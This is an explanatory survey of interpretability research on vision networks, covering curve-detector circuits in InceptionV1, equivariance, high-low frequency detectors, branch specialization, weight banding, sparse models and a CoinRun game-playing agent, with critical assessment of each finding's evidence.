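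In InceptionV1, the weights between an early curve neuron in mixed3a and a full curve neuron in mixed3b form a 5×5 grid. Olah and colleagues had already described how the positive weights in this grid trace out the curve itself when the two neurons prefer similar orientations. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two curves agree better. The team did not know what role the long tail of small weights played.

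The same principle applies in earlier layers. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into proper line and early curve detectors, which in turn combine into the curve detectors in mixed3b. The philosopher Marcin Rabiza describes the team's method in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024). The team drew grids of the weights leading into a neuron, used them to label and group the neurons one layer back, and repeated the step until it reached the input. It then reduced the result to a diagram of neuron families and the connections between them. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the team had to explain only about a fiftieth of them separately because the circuit's neurons are largely rotated copies of one another.

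*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a vision transformer, an architecture that doesn't slide filters over the picture in each layer. The paper traces a feature for upward-arching curves. Colour contrast features in the first layer combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and curves and lines combine into a more complex curve detector in the layer after that. The 2020 evidence that different networks learn curve detectors came from convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and was more about the neurons than the weights between them. The transformer result is a single worked example, but it concerns how the features connect.

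### The network with handwritten weights

The seventh and most unusual kind of evidence was a clean-room reimplementation of curve detection. In software, this means writing a program from a description of what another program does, without copying its code. Olah wrote a short Python program that started with a blank network and filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the team's explanation instead of copying the trained values. Cammarata extended the program for the article. The team called the result an "artificial artificial neural network".

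The team then showed the same drawn curves to the handwritten neurons and the trained ones. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. Among reviewers from other fields, Rabiza concludes that the team's decomposition succeeded and accurately reflects the circuit's organisation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that the handwritten circuit reproduced the main findings from the trained one.

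The experiment shows that the explanation is complete enough for someone to choose working weights from it, which would not be possible with a vague account of lines turning into curves. It also shows that curve detection does not depend mainly on the thousands of small weights that the team could not explain.

The handwritten detectors are weaker evidence that the trained network works the same way, because two programs can give the same answers by different methods. An engineer who had never seen InceptionV1 might also have built a curve detector out of lines. The earlier reading of the weights connects the handwritten version to the trained one, so the fifth and seventh kinds of evidence depend on each other. The handwritten detectors were also less robust to colour and texture. In the trained network, neurons that detect shapes take in more information about texture and colour from layer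 to layer, and the simple version leaves out much of this. Yet the trained detectors are impressive because they cope with real photographs. A close match on drawn curves also falls well short of the standard Goh had set in 2019, which was a readable version that could replace the original.

### The missing detectors

The gaps in orientation remained until Liv Gorton returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders in 2024. By then researchers had used them to separate features that share neurons in language models, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies them to the five layers of the 2020 catalogue. The method approximates the list of activations at one position, x, as a sum:

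x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a direction that represents one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at once. There are two to eight times as many features as neurons, depending on the layer.

Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image and trained on five billion activations in total. Most positions show background and produce little activity, so she sampled strongly active positions more often. For mixed3b she used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where most curve detectors are. She found that Lucent, the PyTorch version of Lucid, had slightly changed one of InceptionV1's normalization layers, which significantly altered the network's behaviour. She corrected the layer before starting.

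When she repeated the 2020 test with drawn curves, some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that no single neuron covered. The network could already represent those curves, but it had spread them over several neurons.

The autoencoder split one of the double curve detectors mainly into three features, two ordinary curve detectors and another double one. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the autoencoder. She trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties on activity, and as the penalty rose, the double feature grew weaker and the two single ones stronger. This suggests that the original double detector was two features in superposition, though a trend over three penalty settings doesn't prove it.

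The method also revised parts of the catalogue. A conv2d1 neuron that the team had been unable to classify contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabors. A boundary detector in mixed3b with a preference for fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton described the work as a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic survey, so it is unclear how much of the catalogue would change.

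### Ten detectors or one

A sparse autoencoder still gives each feature a single direction, so it needs a separate feature for each range of orientations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that this divides up something continuous. Their method groups directions into blocks. Each block is active or inactive as a whole, and the position within an active block carries further information, such as the angle of a curve.

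They gave each block 16 dimensions, and a single block stayed active for curves in every orientation. As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activations moves along a closed loop. Any such loop can be written as a sum of waves that repeat once per turn, twice per turn, three times per turn and so on. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total. Because enough waves can describe any loop, the researchers compared the result with a random baseline and found a large difference.

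The waves help to explain what individual neurons do. Suppose a neuron adds the three in equal amounts, with θ measured from its preferred orientation:

cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ

The sum is 3 at θ = 0, 0 at 45 degrees, and −1 at both 90 and 180 degrees. ReLU leaves essentially one hump around the preferred orientation, like those in the joint tuning test. A neuron that used only the second wave, cos 2θ, would peak at both 0 and 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues think this is why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

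On the new account, the multiplicity of autoencoder features is an artifact of the method, not a property of the network. That is persuasive for autoencoder features, but the ten neurons are physical parts of the network, in the sense that the next layer's weights connect to each of them individually. The new account leaves the weights in *Curve Circuits* just as real, but it changes the claim that features correspond to directions. If the orientation of a curve is one feature, it takes up several dimensions, and each of the ten neurons gives one reading of it.

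Fel and colleagues also predict that deeper layers should encode a contour's curvature together with its position on an object, as cells do in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. Some evidence for this predates the Circuits thread. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested single units the way physiologists test cells. They found many selective for a boundary's curvature wherever the shape appeared, in some cases almost as clearly as the best examples from V4.

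## Repeated and large-scale patterns in the weights, December 2020 to April 2021

Ten curve detectors were easier to explain than ten unrelated neurons would have been, because each is roughly a rotated copy of the others. On 8 December 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, in which they collected similar families from across InceptionV1. They had seen at least some repetition of this kind in every network they had studied that was trained on natural images. Over the next four months, the Clarity team published four more articles on repeated features, on ways of displaying weights, and on patterns that cover a whole branch or layer.

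### Equivariance

The term equivariance comes from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if every transformation g in some set satisfies:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

In words, transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. Convolution is the standard example. If we ignore pooling and filters that skip pixels, shifting a photograph shifts every channel's grid of activations by the same amount.

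For rotation, take ten idealized curve units spaced exactly 36 degrees apart, and let f(x) be the list of their activations at one position. Suppose a curve matches the third unit and weakly excites the units on either side:

f(x) = (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Now let g turn the picture by 36 degrees around that position. The curve matches the fourth unit instead:

f(g·x) = (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

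Shifting every entry of the original list one place to the right gives the same ten numbers as turning the picture once, and this shift is how g acts on the output. After ten turns, both the picture and the list are back where they started. A circle detector is invariant because it gives the same number however the picture is turned.

InceptionV1's real curve neurons satisfy the definition only approximately because their orientations have gaps, which Olah and colleagues called "holes". *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later described extra features that fill several of these gaps.

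Rotated copies of the same feature are most common in early vision. Circle detectors repeat at different sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Some neurons that compare a central colour with the colour around it repeat in different hues, up to the seventh or eighth layer. Hue and rotation can also overlap. For a neuron that responds to green on the left and purple on the right, rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, as does replacing each hue with its opposite. In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs become common, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing snouts.

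Other families fit the definition of equivariance only loosely. InceptionV1 has versions of the same dog-head detector for short and long snouts, and paired detectors for people and dogs. No simple operation on a picture turns a dog into a person. The team acknowledged that these families aren't equivariant in the classical sense, but thought the phenomenon was essentially the same.

### Weights that rotate

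The symmetry of the neurons comes from a symmetry in the weights. If T replaces each feature with its rotated copy, then approximately:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight between two features depends on how their orientations are related, and turning both features together leaves it unchanged. Four early and four late curve neurons, 90 degrees apart, show the pattern with invented weights:

| | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
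|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 0° | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Late 90° | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Late 180° | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Late 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. Suppose a curve at 0 degrees gives early activations of (3, 1, 1, 1), where the 1 at 180 degrees is one of the "echoes" found in early curve neurons. The late totals are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so after ReLU only the correct neuron responds and the echo is gone. Turning the curve by 90 degrees gives early activations of (1, 3, 1, 1) and late outputs of (0, 2, 0, 0), so both shift by one place.

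In InceptionV1 each entry is a small grid of weights, and the grid itself also rotates. Ten early and ten late neurons have 100 grids between them, but if the symmetry were perfect, a researcher would need to understand only ten different ones. The real weights are less regular, and Olah and colleagues chose four evenly spaced curve detectors with clean weights for their diagram.

Circuits are simpler when either the input or the output features are invariant to rotation. Rotating the weights from an invariant feature produces a family of oriented neurons. Oriented neurons can also combine into an invariant one, as when green-purple contrast neurons at different angles form a neuron that detects a green centre in purple surroundings. The grids of weights then show the same pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged.

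### A network with forced symmetry

Researchers had long designed networks with symmetry built in. A fully connected network learns the same edge filter separately at different positions. Convolution avoids this by sliding each filter across the image, and some later designs also force filters to have rotated copies. To test its catalogue of features, the team trained a network of this later kind, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to have 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be rotationally invariant.

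Nobody tuned the network, and its test accuracy was "abysmal", but its version of mixed3b contained counterparts to several of InceptionV1's large families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors of parted fur, and "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves sticking out. The team considered this a successful prediction. The match does support the catalogue, because the design didn't determine which features would have rotated copies. The copies themselves are no evidence, since the design guaranteed that they would appear. The team also judged the match by eye, already knowing what it hoped to find, and didn't report how many of the new network's families had no counterpart.

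### Why symmetry might arise

InceptionV1's design does not require mirrored or rotated copies. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that certain networks must have such structure if they respect a symmetry as a whole.

The proof starts with a network that gives the same answer for any photograph and its mirror image. Mirroring all the filters in the first layer produces a second network, which treats a photograph exactly as the original treats the mirrored photograph, so the two networks always agree. The proof then assumes identifiability, which means that two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons in a layer. The mirrored filters must therefore be the original ones in a different order. Every filter either has a mirrored partner or is its own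 mirror image, and the next layer's weights must follow the same pairing. The theorem doesn't apply to neurons that play no part in the computation.

It isn't known whether this covers InceptionV1, because mathematicians have only partial identifiability results for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a value on unchanged. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with an objective that encouraged mirror symmetry, and those using the smooth function tanh learned symmetric filters and mirrored pairs. With GELU, a close relative of ReLU, a network trained to reproduce its input learned many filters with negated copies, which can pass values on in the same way.

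The theorem also fits some families better than others. A good classifier should give a picture of a dog and its mirror image the same label, which could account for the mirrored pairs in the middle layers. But photographs are rarely upside down, so training on them does little to make a classifier's output invariant to rotation. The rotated curve detectors probably arise instead because small patches of photographs contain curves at every angle.

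### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that Schubert and colleagues found in mixed3a while cataloguing the early layers. Each responds to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and to smooth or blurred areas (low spatial frequency) on the other. These neurons were a surprise, unlike curve detectors, which people had expected and which neuroscientists had already found in animals. The case mattered to the team because the circuits approach might have worked only for intuitive features.

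The photographs that most activated neuron 3a:136 often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's mesh or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also included the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark, so the neuron doesn't simply detect the edges of objects. The researchers drew artificial patterns with a different frequency on each side and varied the angle and the ratio of the frequencies. Each neuron in the family responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

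Judging by the weights, the detectors got their direction by combining earlier, directionless neurons with opposite effects on each side, rather than from neurons that already had a direction. Most of the strong weights into 3a:110 came from two groups of neurons, one that excited it on the left and inhibited it on the right, and one that did the reverse. The same two groups also fed into the other detectors.

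To isolate the groups, Schubert and colleagues used a one-sided form of NMF. Each group is still a non-negative mixture of channels, but its weight at each position may be negative. Here is an invented detector for fine detail on the left:

```
          mesh  feathers  blur
left        2       1      −1
middle      0       0       0
right      −2      −1       1
```

The fine-detail group is (2, 1, 0), with a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The blur group is (0, 0, 1), with the signs reversed. Suppose each group has an activation of 1 where its texture appears, and the detector adds up the groups using these position weights. Detail on the left and blur on the right then give 2, a uniform texture gives 0, and the reverse arrangement gives −2, which ReLU sets to 0. A detector turned by 90 degrees uses the same groups above and below.

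The weights split so neatly partly because of the method. It separates detail from blur because it doesn't allow negative numbers in the groups. If it did, the single pattern (2, 1, −1) would reproduce the whole table. InceptionV1 also passes its channels through a narrow step before mixed3a, which may make the groups cleaner. A separate test is therefore more convincing. When the researchers showed uniform artificial textures to the two groups, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and the angle had little effect on either.

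One neuron in conv2d2 did not fit the pattern. It responds to a contrast between textures and so already has a direction, but its weights to 3a:70 matched those of the ordinary fine-detail neurons, and its direction seemed to make no difference.

In mixed3b, these detectors mainly supply the blur cue for boundary detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by the overall size of their weights from the fifteen detectors, and eight of the top 20 helped detect some kind of boundary. One of them, 3b:345, responds to vertical boundaries. It receives positive weights both from detectors with detail on the left and from those with detail on the right, so it doesn't matter which side is blurred. Negative weights can indicate that an object continues in some direction.

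Eight of the 20 neurons detect boundaries, the most common use the team identified. The other twelve include detectors for bumps, lines, curves and textures. The researchers inferred all these uses from the weights. They didn't report switching off the detectors that feed into the boundary neurons to measure how much worse those neurons performed.

### The evidence for universality

*Zoom In* had called its evidence that similar features form in different networks anecdotal. High-low frequency detectors provided a more demanding case because nobody had designed networks or chosen training data with them in mind. Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other networks, at similar depths:

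| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

These were individual neurons rather than combinations chosen to imitate InceptionV1's, and each network's family covered all directions. NMF also recovered a fine-detail group and a blur group from AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, so the weights were similar too. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise places had candidate neurons for three directions.

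The agreement in depth is less precise than it looks because AlexNet has so few layers that neighbouring ones are more than ten percentage points apart. All four networks are convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the article doesn't list networks in which the team searched and found nothing.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) provides some independent support. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept from one layer's activations. Probes for the high-low frequency contrast were most accurate in the intermediate layers and did comparatively badly in the earliest and latest ones, while accuracy for snakes kept rising with depth. These results are evidence about the depth at which the contrast is easiest to read, but they don't show that single neurons detect it, because a probe can succeed without such a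 neuron.

The most surprising evidence came from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a method much like feature visualization with a diversity term. On the first day they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response, then used the networks to make 20 pictures per neuron that differed as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response to the neuron's best picture. The next day they showed these pictures to the same mouse. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the real responses averaged 75% of the response to the best picture.

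For many neurons, the pictures divided into a part that could contain any piece of a certain texture and a part that needed a fixed pattern. In 76.5% of a random sample of neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. The researchers also took bird outlines from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. Based on the models, 39.2% of neurons responded most to a boundary where only the frequency of the stripes changed, 21.6% to one where only their angle changed, and 38.3% to one where both changed.

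Ding and colleagues cite the Distill article and describe the resemblance as close. In a release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, explained that an animal needs differences in texture and frequency to separate an object from its background. Detecting these differences is therefore useful to both systems.

The mouse neurons match InceptionV1's detectors only partly. They need a particular pattern on the low-frequency side, whereas InceptionV1's detectors respond to blur in general. Covering the fixed part lowered the mouse neurons' response only to 74%, while covering the texture part lowered it to 33%, so the response depends much more on the texture. The striped-bird test was also run only on the models, which are themselves convolutional networks, though showing the synthesized pictures to real mice partly addresses that concern. The evidence for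 universality in this family is now good in convolutional networks and suggestive in one animal, but it falls far short of establishing a periodic table of visual features.

### How to display weights

In *Visualizing Weights*, published on 4 February 2021, Voss and colleagues collected the methods the team had used to read circuits. The quickest method is to reduce a neuron's input channels to three groups with one-sided NMF and display them as red, green and blue. The picture shows whether the weights have any spatial structure, but not what the neuron does.

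The team put feature visualizations beside the weights to label the inputs. It could also treat the weights at each position as a direction over the previous layer's neurons and visualize that direction. This second method fails when one position responds to several unrelated things, because a single picture can't show them all.

For connections that span more than one layer, the team used the same approximation as for InceptionV1's compressed steps. If h = ReLU(Ax) and y = Bh, leaving out ReLU gives y ≈ BAx, and the team called the product BA the expanded weights. In practice the program replaces each non-linear operation with the closest linear one and then computes derivatives, so nobody has to find where the software stores each table of weights. Neuron 3b:208, for example, combines several neurons that compare black-and-white areas with coloured ones. Its expanded weights, one layer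 further back, show that, overall, it responds when the centre lacks colour.

Boundary detectors show how the approximation can fail. Let L and R be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right, and let a boundary neuron add two high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways:

y = ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

If L = 3 and R = 1, the output is 2. Without ReLU, the formula becomes (L − R) + (R − L), which is always 0. The expanded weights therefore make fine detail appear to have no effect on the neuron, though it has a strong effect in both directions. The team proposed looking at the derivative for a particular picture, or the largest derivative any picture could produce, but left these methods for a future article.

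Researchers also have to choose which of the many weights to look at. The team generally chose the largest, but because some neurons are polysemantic, it suspected that an important part of the explanation could be in the long tail of small ones. Grouping neurons with NMF reduces the number of things to look at, but the groups can themselves be polysemantic, and ReLU acts on individual neurons, not groups. The team saw some hope in sparse networks, which have few nonzero weights, but thought it speculative to draw conclusions from them about ordinary networks.

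### Branch specialization

Individual circuits are tiny compared with a network, and in two April articles researchers looked for larger structures. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined networks whose layers divide into parallel branches. The oldest example was in AlexNet, whose designers split its early layers to train it on two graphics processors. One half of the first layer learned black-and-white edge filters and the other learned coloured patches.

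InceptionV1's branches with 5×5 filters specialise even more clearly. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has 32 of the 256 neurons but all nine of the detectors that compare black-and-white areas with coloured ones. In mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 neurons and all 30 of the curve-related ones. If neurons had been assigned to branches at random, the chance of all nine colour detectors being in the 5×5 branch would be about (1/8)⁹, or less than one in 100 million. For the 30 curve-related neurons, it would be about (1/5)³⁰, or less than one in 10²⁰.

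These numbers rule out a purely random arrangement, but the evidence is weaker than they make it look. Curve neurons at neighbouring angles use much the same inputs, so 30 of them in one branch aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence. The 5×5 branches also have the largest filters, which may suit curves. Voss and colleagues answered that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features. If filter size were the whole explanation, they would expect curves in mixed3a's 5×5 branch too, and colour in mixed3b's. This argument is reasonable, but the curves in mixed3a are at an earlier stage and may not need such large filters. Training the same network with equal filter sizes in every branch would have been a better test.

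They suspected a feedback loop in which the early part of a branch learns features that the later part can use, and the later part learns features that it can build from what the early part supplies. A small initial difference between branches would then grow.

The feedback loop explains why branches differ, but not why they keep dividing the same way. The colour split in AlexNet reappeared when the team retrained it, when it trained other networks with two branches at the start, and when it trained on photographs of places. Perhaps ordinary networks already have this division and branches just make it visible. To check, the researchers took the weights between the first two layers of networks without branches there, ignored their signs, and applied singular value decomposition. This method breaks a table of numbers into patterns and ranks them by how much of the table they account for. The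 strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate high frequencies from low.

That suggested that a network with more branches would also divide by frequency. The team trained a small network whose first layer had four branches. One branch learned high-frequency black-and-white filters, another learned medium-frequency filters that were mostly black and white, a third learned medium-frequency colour filters, and the fourth learned low-frequency colour filters. This is the best evidence in the article, because structure in one kind of network predicted the outcome of training another kind. But it covers only the first layer, and the team sorted the filters by eye.

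Distill published the article with a comment by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. Brains also have specialised pathways, such as one visual pathway that identifies objects and another that represents where they are. Nolan and Hawes wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each region to need its own developmental instructions, and they were struck that specialisation could arise without them. On this view, whatever separates the pathways during development may matter most. They suggested building networks with brain-like branches and comparing the effects of disrupting corresponding parts, including the populations of neurons that early Alzheimer's disease damages. Voss and colleagues had been more cautious about comparing networks with brains, since none of them was a neuroscientist.

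### Weight banding

Schubert discovered the last of the large patterns by accident and thought it was a bug. When he displayed the weights of InceptionV1's final convolutional layer as three coloured NMF groups, almost every neuron showed horizontal stripes. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues found the same stripes in ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

A horizontal stripe means that the weights change from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right. The neuron's response therefore depends on a feature's vertical position but very little on its exact horizontal position. Petrov and colleagues connected this with global average pooling, which many networks, though not AlexNet, apply after the last convolution. Pooling replaces each channel's grid with its average, so the next layer receives no information about whether a feature was at the top or the bottom.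 The researchers proposed that the stripes record relative height before pooling removes it.

They built a simplified network with six groups of convolutions, trained it on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result in the last layers |
|---|---|
| none | horizontal stripes |
| all pictures turned by 90 degrees | vertical stripes |
| no global average pooling | no stripes |
| averaging along rows only, so that height survives | stripes absent from the last layer but clear in the one before |

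The rotated pictures are a good control because a programming error or a numerical quirk would have left the stripes horizontal. The direction of the stripes must therefore come from the photographs, in which the top and bottom differ far more than the left and right.

The evidence about pooling is less clear. Removing the step gave the following layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, meaning it fitted its training pictures too closely. Either change could have affected the stripes. Averaging along rows also gave a result the researchers hadn't expected, because a network that keeps information about height shouldn't need stripes in any layer if they exist only to save that information.

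Petrov and colleagues repeated the two changes that had the clearest effects, training InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch. Rotating the images rotated the stripes in all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. Pooling is therefore a likely cause in some networks but can't be the only one. The proposed explanation implies that a network without stripes loses information about vertical position, but the experiments didn't test this.

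In *Weight Banding*, Petrov and colleagues changed the design of networks, retrained them and observed the effect on the weights, which was rare in the Circuits thread. Olah had hoped in 2019 that interpretability would help people design networks deliberately, but Petrov and colleagues had no design advice and couldn't say whether stripes were good or bad. They were also unsure whether anyone had yet had significant success using interpretability to improve a network's design, and took this as a sign of serious limits in their own work.

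### Reading weights after 2021

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the hope that sparse networks would be easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

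The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it when they fixed every other component at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance.

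The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The main components have 41 connections, including these nine, so someone might be able to find the mechanism from the weights alone. Gao and colleagues were less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and other components that they left out of their description have more than 1,200.

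The bracket circuit led to a successful prediction. Because it averages its evidence of opening brackets over all the preceding text, a very long list should dilute the count. The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Interpreting each circuit took one researcher about a day, compared with months for the curve detectors, but the researchers had picked three circuits that looked simple.

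The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading systems. To learn about dense models, they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation type in the sparse model and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. They described this work as preliminary.

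In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic tried to interpret a dense, single-layer model with 2.9 million parameters without changing how it was trained. They multiplied its weight matrices together to get about 331 million direct weights between readable items, such as the pieces of text the model receives and the pieces it can predict. These "virtual weights" resemble the expanded weights of 2021.

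Some of the largest weights had no useful function. When the input is "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight makes the model more likely to predict "utions" next. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one. Such interference weights are a consequence of superposition. The model has to fit thousands of items into 256 dimensions, so many of them overlap.

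This is a reason for caution about the team's habit of looking at the largest weights, though nobody has made the same measurements on InceptionV1. Large weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones sensibly favoured pieces of Chinese characters. To tell useful weights from misleading ones, Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changed the model's predictions. Deleting the least influential 70% of the virtual weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), compared with a total error of about 3.3 nats. Deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats.

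A one-layer model still had tens of millions of weights to interpret. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights improved predictions on average, so ranking them better probably wouldn't shorten the list much. Turner and colleagues also cite Drori, who repeated the weight-sparse training and found that the small, readable circuits it produced could misrepresent what the model computes. They think it is more promising to describe the model using different features, chosen so that most of the weights between them can be discarded, but they haven't yet found such a set.

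## Multimodal neurons and vision in game-playing agents, 2020 to 2021

By late 2020, almost everything the Clarity team had explained was in networks that classify photographs. In two Distill articles separate from the Circuits thread, members of the team and their colleagues tried the same tools on a network that plays a video game and on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

### An agent that plays CoinRun

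In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and those that lead to a reward become more likely. The coin is the only reward. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

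The agent's network has five convolutional layers and takes one 64×64-pixel image at a time as input. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions and also a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level.

To find out which objects raise or lower this value, the researchers used a method of attribution called integrated gradients. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had multiplied each activation by its derivative, which gives a total credit of 2 when a score of 1 comes from multiplying two inputs of 1. Integrated gradients instead raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and averages the derivatives along the way. If A is the list of activations in a layer, F is the value as a function of them and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, the attribution is:

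A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

In the example with two inputs, each derivative rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so each input gets a credit of 0.5 and the total is correct.

Hilton and colleagues then applied NMF to the attributions from a few thousand moments of play. This produced groups of channels that responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Their interface coloured these objects on the game screen and showed whether each one was good or bad for the agent.

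The agent failed on fewer than 1% of levels, and the interface often showed a likely reason. In one case an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The network has no memory, so the agent jumped as if the buzzsaw were gone, and hit it. In another case the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown shape in the background.

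Some attributions had an unexpected sign, perhaps because objects in the game occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Because coins and the end of the level occur together, a high value near a coin also doesn't show which of the two the agent is pursuing.

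### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

The researchers tested their labels by editing the network. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the following matrix removes it from any list of activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that the layer no longer received that direction. In practice, each direction was close to a single channel, so the edit did little more than disconnect that channel. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and measured the share that the agent failed because of each object.

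| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The intended failures increased and most of the others barely changed. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased after the second edit, possibly because enemies can turn around. These results are much better evidence than the dog-head edit in Olah's 2020 talk, which came without figures. A month earlier, Leavitt and Morcos had asked for predictions about which particular abilities an intervention should damage, and this experiment comes close to that.

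The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed on 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit had about 39% of the full effect. Repeating the edit never raised this above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not show.

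### The diversity hypothesis

All these results came from the third convolutional layer, because the researchers found features in the other layers much harder to interpret. The third layer locates objects, and CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects. The game has few visual patterns and a few simple rules, and features at both of those levels of abstraction were hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at that level. Without diversity, a network can memorize instead of learning anything general.

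They tested this by training agents on fixed sets of levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers independently judged how many of the eight features in each interface made sense. The table averages the results across the two agents and, for readability, across the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
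| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

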